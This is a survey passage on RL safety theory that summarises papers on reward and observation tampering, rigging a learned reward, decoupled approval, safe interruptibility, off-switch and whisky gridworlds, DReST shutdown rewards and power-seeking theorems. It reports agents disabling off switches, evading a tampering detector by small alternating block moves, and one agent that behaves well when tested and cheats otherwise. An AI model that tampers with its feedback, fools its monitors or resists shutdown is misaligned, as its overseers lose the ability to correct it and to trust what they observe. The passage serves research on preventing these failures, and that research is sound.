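In a second version of the grid, the agent can tamper with its observations instead of its reward function. The agent sees only the four squares to its upper right, and the reward counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area in that view. Two tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. This incentive exists because the agent's actions can change how its observations relate to the world, and that relation affects the reward.

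One proposed remedy is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. In this grid, it could reward the agent only for moving one step up, moving right and stopping. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but they admit that rewarding one exact policy has little practical use, because programming that policy directly would usually be easier.

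The other remedy applies the reward to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped four fake diamonds to its lens doesn't believe that there are four diamonds, so it gains nothing. This depends on the beliefs tracking the real diamonds, which is easy in the grid because the view starts out accurate and adding a fifth fake object clears all the fakes. The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is simple in a grid with a few labelled objects but may be very hard in a large neural network.

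### Steering what one learns to want

An agent might influence the process by which it learns a reward function, instead of editing a finished one. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. They define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each candidate reward function after any complete history of actions and observations.

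They define two good properties. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent ends up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. By their Theorem 4, every unriggable process has the same average reward function as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

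A chess example shows why the weaker property isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can press a button so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins instead. With or without the button, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

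Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process is riggable, its reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal agent takes a course certain to be worse, by *every* reward function it might learn, than another it could have taken. Suppose a child will want to be a banker if it asks its mother and a doctor if it asks its father. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor 1, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal. The child asks the mother and gets 9, because asking the father would leave it with a goal worth only 1.

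Armstrong and colleagues turn this story into a four-by-three gridworld. Money lies directly north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope directly south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker reward gives 10 for the money, the doctor reward gives 1 for the stethoscope, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent assigns each reward function a probability of one half.

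They compare an ordinary learner, which adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, with a counterfactual learner. The counterfactual learner uses the reward function it would have acquired by walking straight to the mother. The table shows each agent's best plan:

| What the parents will answer | Ordinary learner | Its own estimate | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
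| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner has learned that the mother will say "banker", but its reward function changes only when it asks her. It therefore walks to her and back unnecessarily, while the counterfactual learner goes straight to the money. In the second row, the ordinary learner avoids asking because either answer would replace a half-share of the banker reward with the doctor reward.

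Unlike the rocks-and-diamonds agents, these agents learned by trial and error. Armstrong and colleagues used Q-learning, an algorithm that updates its estimated values after every step, and ran it 1,000 times for each case. The agents tried a random action 10% of the time. On average, they approached the values in the table, though slowly in the third case.

The result was unsurprising because the environment has only 36 states (twelve squares times three possible states of belief), and Q-learning normally finds the optimal policy when it can visit every state of such a small table repeatedly. The values can also be calculated by hand. The trip to the mother and back to the money takes five steps, so it is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The run tested only how long learning takes in a problem with a known answer. The designers fixed the parents' answers, which made the process riggable and so satisfied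 the theorem's main condition.

The comparison in the third row also depends on which parent's answer counts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues use the mother's, as the counterfactual learner does by definition. If the father's answer were correct, the ordinary learner would get its 5.2 and the counterfactual learner only 2.25. In the first row, going straight north is better than visiting the mother first under both reward functions, so the ordinary learner does worse whichever one is used for scoring.

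Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to settle a great deal in advance.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proves results about learning algorithms instead of optimal policies. It uses a *corrupt-feedback MDP*, an ordinary MDP plus a function that may alter the supervisor's feedback before it reaches the agent. The alteration depends on the state of the world, so the agent can influence it.

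The feedback here is approval, a number the supervisor gives each action that already accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest approval and doesn't plan ahead. In the usual set-up, the agent takes an action and receives the approval for that same action, so if the action corrupts the feedback, the agent only ever sees a corrupted rating of it.

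*Decoupled approval* changes one step. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that approval.

An example in the paper's appendix has two states and two actions. The good action has a true approval of 1. The tampering action has a true approval of 0, but it leads to a state that adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. With ordinary approval, the agent sees 1 for the good action and 10 for the tampering one, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, if the agent currently takes each action half the time, the corruption adds 5 on average whichever action it asks about. The agent therefore sees an average of 6 for the good action and 5 for the tampering one.

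The general proof follows the same reasoning. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters in proportion to the feedback. If δ(k) is the true approval of the queried action k, c is the corruption, and g(k) is the direction that makes k more likely, the expected adjustment is

E[(δ(k) + c)·g(k)] = E[δ(k)·g(k)] + E[c]·E[g(k)].

The corruption can be separated this way because the agent draws its query independently of the action that caused the corruption. The average of g(k) under the agent's policy is always zero, so the last term vanishes, and the expected adjustment is the same as if nobody had tampered (Proposition 7). For a Q-learning version, Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between learned values converge to the differences in true approval (Proposition 10).

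The proofs assume that the corruption adds a fixed amount in each state, whichever action the agent asks about. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, since no agent could learn if the corruption always replaced the feedback with a constant. But Uesato and colleagues consider this one too strong for many real settings. It fails if taking an action can raise the feedback for questions about that action in particular. The proofs also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate.

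### When independence isn't enough

The two-state example is most useful as a counterexample. In its Q-learning version, the agent can have an incentive to tamper even if the queried action can't affect its own feedback, unless the algorithm includes a correction that gives more weight to rarely asked questions.

The two draws are independent given the current policy, but the policy changes during training. When it favours the tampering action, the agent both takes that action and asks about it often, so it tends to ask about tampering when the feedback is inflated. It tends to ask about the good action when the policy favours that action and the feedback is not inflated. Over the whole of training, the tampering action therefore looks better than it is.

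Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs that favoured the good action on more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning did so in 98% of runs, the same algorithm without the correction in 15%, and ordinary approval learning in none. In the policy-gradient version, decoupled approval did so in 95% of runs and ordinary approval in none. Uesato and colleagues attribute the failures to unfavourable starting values that kept the agent from exploring enough.

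This environment satisfies the corruption assumption exactly, and the supervisor's approval is accurate by definition. The runs tested whether finite training comes close to the limit in the proof, and showed the effect of omitting a step the proof needs. A diagram of a single decision would be easy to misread here, because its arrows show no effect of the queried action on the feedback, while the incentive arises from the training process.

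A two-state example might be a special case, so Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. They made the corruptions larger than the rewards and counted an agent as successful if it achieved more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in all 1,000 environments, and the ordinary approval agent succeeded in 35%. The second result is useful because the proof doesn't determine how often ordinary approval fails.

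### Apples and movable blocks

The largest experiment uses REALab, a simulated 3D world in which every feedback channel is a physical object. In the main version, two blocks store each number as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the feedback for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode. Kumar and colleagues describe the platform as a unit test for agent designs, to be run before using them where tampering matters.

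In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. These are the results after training on roughly 100 million steps (the standard agents trained for three times as long):

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
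|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on feedback it cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows a baseline agent that has nothing to gain from tampering. It still disturbs the blocks in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the decoupled policy-gradient agent.

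Most of the reduction in tampering comes before decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, switching from standard reinforcement learning to ordinary approval cuts tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling then cuts it to 12%. An agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to look for the blocks. Videos show the ordinary approval agents gathering apples as intended until they come across a block, which they throw. How much decoupling matters therefore depends on whether the blocks lie along the agent's route.

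For their tampering penalty, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering and end the episode. The detector ended 98% of episodes for an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

REALab does not satisfy the proof's assumption about corruption, as Uesato and colleagues say. The policies are also neural networks, while the Q-learning theorem covers tabular Q-learning. The theorem therefore does not apply to this experiment, and the low tampering rates are evidence that the method tolerates some violation of its assumptions. This evidence comes from two training runs per agent, and tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between runs for all but the standard agents.

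A second task, in which the agent gathers good objects and avoids bad ones, is less informative because every approval-based agent tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the approval signal, which they had trained to penalize tampering.

The approval ratings in all of these runs were accurate by design, because they came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. Decoupling makes a human supervisor's job harder, because she has to judge actions the agent never took and imagine their consequences.

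## What does training add when the theorem is about a learning algorithm?

Uesato and colleagues proved what their algorithm would learn, so their training runs could check the prediction, at least in the small environments that met the proof's assumptions. Some older theorems similarly predict whether an agent that people sometimes stop or override during learning will learn to prevent this. The prediction depends on the learning algorithm, and two of the most common, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in a single term of their update rules.

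### Q-learning and Sarsa

Both algorithms keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. The target is the reward the agent has just received plus γ times an estimate of what the next state is worth. The algorithms take that estimate from different entries:

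- Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state, whatever the agent does there.
- Sarsa uses the entry for the action that the agent actually takes in the next state.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and, with a small probability ε, a random one. In an ordinary MDP, Sarsa and Q-learning both converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and ε falls to 0. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including the random moves, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and learns the value of the best behaviour while the agent behaves differently. This difference matters a great deal if someone else sometimes picks the action.

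### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, which earns it nothing. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns give it a reason to stay indoors. A robot could learn to disable its off switch in the same way.

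Their remedy first redescribes an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another one, such as standing still, rather than as an event in the environment. *Safe interruptibility* then means that the agent learns a policy that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again, even though its experience was full of interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that anyone can add an override to any policy. The difficulty is that overriding an agent during training may change what it learns.

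A safely interruptible agent leaves its switch alone because interruptions don't affect its estimates, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers to the human because the human's decision carries information.

### One interrupted transition

Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an MDP with two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. An operator can interrupt the agent only in state 2, by forcing it to take b.

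Without interruptions, the agent does best to take a every time, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Suppose that it has already learned the correct values for that case:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| State 2 | 2 | 1 |

Now the agent takes a in state 1, receives 1 and arrives in state 2, where the operator forces it to take b. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for a in state 1 changes as follows:

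- Under Q-learning, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because 2 is the highest entry for state 2. The entry stays at 2.
- Under Sarsa, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because the agent actually took b. The entry falls to 1.75.

The Sarsa agent now prefers b in state 1, since 1.9 is more than 1.75, so it stays where nobody can interrupt it. It may try a again while it is still exploring. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the agent is right to avoid state 2, because always taking a is worth at most 1.75 and staying in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The Q-learning agent also learns from the forced action, but its table doesn't change. Taking b in state 2 pays 0 and is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the value already in the table.

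Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible (Theorem 14) and that Sarsa is not (Theorem 15). They also prove that one change makes Sarsa safely interruptible (Theorem 17). The modified algorithm, *Safe Sarsa*, computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator forced a different one. In the example, it would nearly always draw action a, so the target would be 2, as in Q-learning.

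All of this holds in the limit of endless training, under demanding conditions. If the operator always interrupted the agent in some state, it could never find out what its other actions do there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some interruptions fail, at a rate that shrinks to zero. One schedule that satisfies their proof sets both the exploration rate ε and the failure rate to 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, so a press of the button fails one time in ten on the 100th visit. If the operator presses it on every visit, the agent takes an uninterrupted random action on the nth visit with probability 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but the agent can expect only about 14 such actions in the first million visits.

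The proof therefore requires a button that sometimes doesn't work, mostly early in training, when the agent is least competent. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. For that agent, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. They didn't train any agents, and they left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without a table of values, can be made safe as easily.

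### The off-switch gridworld

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced eight environments for testing safety problems, one of them about interruption. The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal through a narrow corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which holds it there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer.

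Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the route by way of the button takes 12, so they return 42 and 38. An interrupted agent gets −1 on each of its 100 steps, so the direct route returns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average. Pressing the button therefore gains 67 for an agent that counts interruptions as part of the task, but loses 4 for one that learns as if nobody will interrupt it.

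Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that use neural networks. Rainbow is an elaborate version of Q-learning, and A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly, using a learned estimate of each state's value. They trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted.

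The match depended on which move Rainbow learned from. While an interruption lasts, the environment replaces the agent's chosen move (left, towards the goal) with a push upwards against the wall. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow so that it updated its estimate for the move the environment carried out. Otherwise it would have learned that moving left sometimes gets the agent stuck for the rest of the episode. It would then have treated the interruption as part of how the corridor works, and pressing the button to avoid it would have been good planning.

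Strictly, the theorem covered neither agent. It applies to tabular learning, and Rainbow uses a neural network, so the run was evidence that the prediction also holds for a network. A2C's behaviour fits the reasoning about on-policy learning, but Orseau and Armstrong had proved nothing about A2C.

In a second environment, ignoring interference harms the agent. The agent can drink whisky on its way to some gold, for a bonus of 5, but afterwards it moves at random 90% of the time. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow drank the whisky, because Q-learning estimates what the agent could earn if it could still choose every move. When they used the Sarsa update instead, the agent walked around the whisky. A designer wants an agent to ignore interruptions from an off switch but to take damage to itself into account.

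*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on several of these grids, including the off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's theorems do not apply to these tests, because a language model that reads a description of a grid is not updating a table of values from its interruptions.

### What decides whether an algorithm adapts

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning does not correctly explain the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning, contrary to what Leike and colleagues proposed. The paper's model, the *modified-action MDP*, adds a rule to an ordinary MDP that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule can represent an off switch, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting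 the agent act.

There are two ways to extend Sarsa to such a problem. *Empirical Sarsa* computes its target with the action that the environment executed, while *virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Both are on-policy, yet Langlois and Everitt prove that virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. What matters is the equation that an algorithm satisfies in the limit:

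| Algorithm | Policy it aims at in the limit | Off-switch grid | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best policy if nobody modified its actions | Leaves the switch alone | Drinks it |
| Virtual Sarsa | Best policy if nobody modified its actions | Leaves the switch alone | Drinks it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Allows for modifications at later steps, but not at the present one | Disables the switch | Avoids it |
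| Evolution strategy | Best policy given the modifications | Disables the switch | Avoids it |

An evolution strategy treats the policy as a black box. It tries out variations, measures the total reward of each and keeps what works. The last two columns report what Langlois and Everitt's trained agents did in slightly altered versions of the 2017 grids. No algorithm got both right, because an algorithm either takes modifications into account or doesn't. A designer can get both right by treating the two cases differently. If a Q-learning agent records the move it intended after drinking the whisky, instead of the random move that followed, it treats the stumbling as part of its environment and learns to avoid the flask. Leike and colleagues made the opposite choice when they changed Rainbow.

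Both grids only separate algorithms that adapt from algorithms that don't. Langlois and Everitt designed another environment to separate the two kinds of adaptation. In it, a supervisor tests the agent in a simulation. The agent first chooses to work in reality or in the simulation, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task gives a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the flaw gives 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

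| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten rule. An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The Q-learning agent falls into the supervisor's trap every time, because its table doesn't represent the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa learns that reality ends badly and chooses the simulation, where nobody checks. The evolution strategy finds a policy that behaves well when tested and cheats otherwise. Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of these agents to have because their cheating is easy to see,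 even though they earn the least.

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The proofs already guarantee this for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, given enough exploration, but they don't guarantee it for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt prove which policy maximises reward, but the evolution strategy is a local search that can get stuck on an inferior one. The runs therefore show that an ordinary search does reach the deceptive policy, although it needed far more data than the other algorithms.

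Theory also leaves open what Empirical Sarsa does in some cases. It converges if its equations have a solution, but Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which they have none. The agent has three actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and action 2 a reward of −2, and each ends the episode. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, but if the agent's policy is certain to choose action 3, the environment executes action 2 instead. With γ = 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 unless the agent is certain to choose it, so the agent should always choose it. But once it does, action 3 is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and action 1 is better. No policy is stable, so the algorithm has nothing to converge to.

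A last experiment included REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. Three actions give rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tends to execute whichever action the agent's policy makes least likely. Choosing at random would average 0. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the action with reward 1 and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, so that the environment would execute the best one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, so the experiment goes beyond the theory. This matters because A2C and the algorithms in the next group of experiments are also policy-gradient methods.

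### A reward for varying the time of shutdown

Safe interruptibility depends on the choice of algorithm. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) keep a standard algorithm and change the reward. They want an agent that prefers some courses of action to others when both end in shutdown at the same time, but has no preference between an earlier shutdown and a later one. By their definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

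Their agents collect coins in gridworlds. In the main example, the episode ends after 4 steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds another 4. There are coins worth 1, 2 and 3. Without the button, the best coin within reach is the one worth 2, and with it the agent can reach the one worth 3. Thornley and colleagues score a policy on two measures:

- *Usefulness* is the value of the coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in an episode of the length it chose.
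- *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, which with two lengths runs from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (each half the time).

An ordinary reward for coins gives the agent a reason to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues replace it with the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, without being able to tell one round from another. In round i, a coin of value c pays

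λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long episodes. The power of λ lowers the reward for a length the more often the agent has chosen it.

The paper's experiments use λ = 0.9 and 64 rounds. Suppose the agent always collects the best coin, so that c/m is 1 (ignoring the small discount for the time taken to reach it). If it chooses the same length in every round, its rewards shrink steadily and total 18.8. If it chooses the length by tossing a fair coin in each round, they total 66.9 on average.

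By Theorem 5.1, any policy that maximises expected reward over more than one round is maximally useful and maximally neutral. As stated, this is too strong, and the paper's own settings provide a counterexample. Suppose the agent chooses the short episode with probability p and the long one with probability q = 1 − p. The average payment in round i is then

[p(1 − 0.1p)^(i−1) + q(1 − 0.1q)^(i−1)] / 0.9^((i−1)/2).

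Over 64 rounds, the total is 66.9 for p = 0.5 and 67.6 for p = 0.68. The total is higher for p = 0.68 because the formula gives a large bonus for choosing a length that the agent has rarely chosen. If the agent has chosen the same length 63 times and then switches, that round adds about 28. Over 32 rounds, p = 0.5 does give the highest total, so the theorem seems to need a limit on the number of rounds that depends on λ.

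This weakens the proposal only slightly. A choice of 68 to 32 is still random, with a neutrality of 0.90, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the argument for shutdownability needs only a choice that is not trivially random.

Thornley and colleagues trained their agents with a version of REINFORCE that stores the policy in a table. They avoided Q-learning because standard value-based methods can't learn a stochastic policy, so the algorithm with the best guarantee against resisting interruption is unsuitable for DReST training. In the main grid and eight others, the DReST agents learned to be both useful and neutral. They needed only slightly more rounds to learn to collect coins than agents trained with the ordinary reward.

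Each agent learned one small grid, so the runs tested little beyond whether REINFORCE can find a random policy with this reward. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids for 100 million steps and tested them on 200 variants of layouts kept out of training. They used A2C and PPO, two modern algorithms that rely on value estimates. A DReST agent can't remember earlier rounds, so the same move in the same position earns different rewards at different times, which could destabilise those estimates. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written versions of the problem, in which it picks one of five courses of action.

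| DReST agent | Usefulness in testing | Neutrality in testing |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The neural networks were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than networks trained on the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice protects the agent from overfitting to the training grids. The language model and one trained on the ordinary reward were equally useful, since both got the maximum. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes these results as near-optimal, which is fair for the language model but overstates the networks' results. An agent with a neutrality of 0.75 that behaved the same way in every grid would choose one length about 79% of the time. The language model also had an easier task, because it chose from a list of five options and did not have to navigate.

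These agents press the button that delays shutdown about half the time, so the argument that such an agent won't resist being turned off needs a further step. Outside a gridworld, an agent rarely chooses exactly when it will be shut down and only shifts the odds. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that, under some further conditions, an agent with the trained preferences ignores those odds. It adds up how well each plan does for every possible time of shutdown and picks the plan with the highest sum.

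For example, suppose that an agent that leaves its switch alone gets 2 if the shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, with equal chances. Disabling the switch lowers both payoffs by 1 but makes a late shutdown 99% likely. An ordinary maximiser compares the expected payoffs, 6 for leaving the switch alone and 8.92 for disabling it, and disables it. The neutral agent adds the payoffs without weighting them by probability, compares 2 + 10 = 12 with 1 + 9 = 10, and leaves the switch alone. The grids contain no such gambles, so the runs test only whether training produces the preferences. The rest of the case depends on the proof.

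### When a run and a theorem disagree

If a trained agent does something that a theorem about its algorithm rules out, the usual explanation is that the experiment broke one of the theorem's conditions. If Leike and colleagues had not changed Rainbow's code, it would probably have learned to press the button. This would not have contradicted the proof, which is about an algorithm that updates on the executed action. In a milder case, Virtual Sarsa's average chance of disabling the switch rose near the end of Langlois and Everitt's off-switch runs, and single runs swung between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think their learning rate caused this, because they kept it at 0.1 although the proof requires it to shrink.

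They had kept the learning rate fixed because the rate that satisfies the proof, 1/n on the nth visit, was far too slow. If an agent stuck under interruption loses 1 at every step forever, its true value at γ = 0.99 is −100. With the 1/n rate, an estimate that starts at 0 will be only about −15 after ten million visits, and will take about 10³⁰ visits to get halfway to −100. With a fixed rate of 0.1, it gets halfway in about 700. An agent may come to prefer the button well before its estimate is accurate, but a researcher who used the proof's rate could easily have stopped too soon and reported a mismatch.

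Stopping too soon can also make an agent look better than it is. In the simulation experiment, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with the honest policy because of how the program broke ties between equal entries, and they earned close to 2 per episode. With further training, they learned to exploit the flaw, and their rewards fell. Someone who looked only at the early part of the run might have concluded that the theorem was wrong and the agents were trustworthy.

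The remaining possibility is that the theorem is false, and a training run is a poor way to find that out. If a DReST agent trained for 64 rounds at a time settled on a split of 68 to 32, its neutrality of 0.90 would look like the usual shortfall of finite training, even though the agent had found the best policy. Computing the expected reward of each split exposes the error because it involves no learning, which rules out the learning rate and the length of training as causes. When a run and a theorem disagree in an environment this small, it makes sense to solve the environment exactly before training for longer.

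## How do theorists handle the gap between optimal and trained policies?

Proofs about Q-learning or Sarsa deal with training directly, but each covers only one algorithm. The theorems that count goals are meant to apply more broadly, so researchers have tried to replace optimality with a weaker condition that a trained agent might satisfy. Every replacement so far has added a new assumption, and small examples are useful for testing how much that assumption matters.

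### Power for an agent that can't find everything

Turner and colleagues made an early attempt themselves with their second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns that policy. The measure is

POWER_pol(s, γ) = average over reward functions of (1 − γ) × V_pol(next state),

where V_pol is the value of following the policy that pol returned. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is the same as ordinary POWER.

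Their example is the graph with two easy final states on the left and, on the right, one easy state and two hidden ones. Each hidden state needs one particular action out of 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. With uniform random rewards and γ close to 1, the POWER_pol of the two middle states is:

| What the agent knows | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
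| Every route except the two hidden actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Every route | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Once the agent has learned the easy routes, it seeks power by going left, but it would go right to seek power if it learned the remaining routes. Whether a move counts as power-seeking therefore depends on what the agent has learned as well as on the environment.

To use this measure, someone has to specify pol by describing what the agent would do for every goal it might have, which is most of what people wanted the theorem to predict. The swapping argument behind the original proofs also fails for this measure. When two states exchange rewards, an optimal agent follows the higher reward to its new place, but an agent that doesn't know the hidden actions can't reach a reward that has moved to a hidden state. Proposition 6.6 ranks the right-hand state above the left-hand one for most reward distributions.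 The middle row of the table shows that this ranking is false for an agent that knows only the easy routes. Turner and colleagues left theorems about suboptimal policies to future work.

### Decision rules that respond to a shuffle

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the optimal policy with any procedure that takes an adjustable input, which they call a parameter, and produces a choice. The parameter could be a reward function or a number between 1 and 6.

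They simplify Pac-Man to three endings, in which the player dies to a ghost, reaches an apple or reaches a cherry. The endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which makes six possible parameters. Four different rules then choose an ending. A maximiser takes the highest utility and a minimiser takes the lowest. A Boltzmann rule picks each ending with probability proportional to e raised to its utility, so it usually picks the best one but sometimes errs. A satisficer picks at random among the endings with a utility of at least 3. The chance that each rule picks the ghost is:

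| Utility of the ghost | Orderings | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 100% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann rule each favour fruit over the ghost in four of the six orderings. Turner and Tadepalli claim the same for the satisficer in their caption, but by their numbers it favours fruit in only two orderings and ties in the other four. It still satisfies their theorem, because it never favours the ghost over fruit.

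The general property is retargetability. Let A be one set of outcomes (here the ghost) and B another (here the two fruits). A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of shuffling the parameter that meet three conditions:

1. Each shuffle turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The shuffled parameters are still allowed as inputs.
3. Different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

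The proof works by counting. If k members of an orbit favour A, the n shuffles turn them into n × k different members that favour B, so at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. For the maximiser, with utilities listed in the order ghost, apple, cherry, the orderings that favour the ghost are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping it with the cherry's gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four are different and all favour fruit, so four orderings favour fruit and two favour the ghost.

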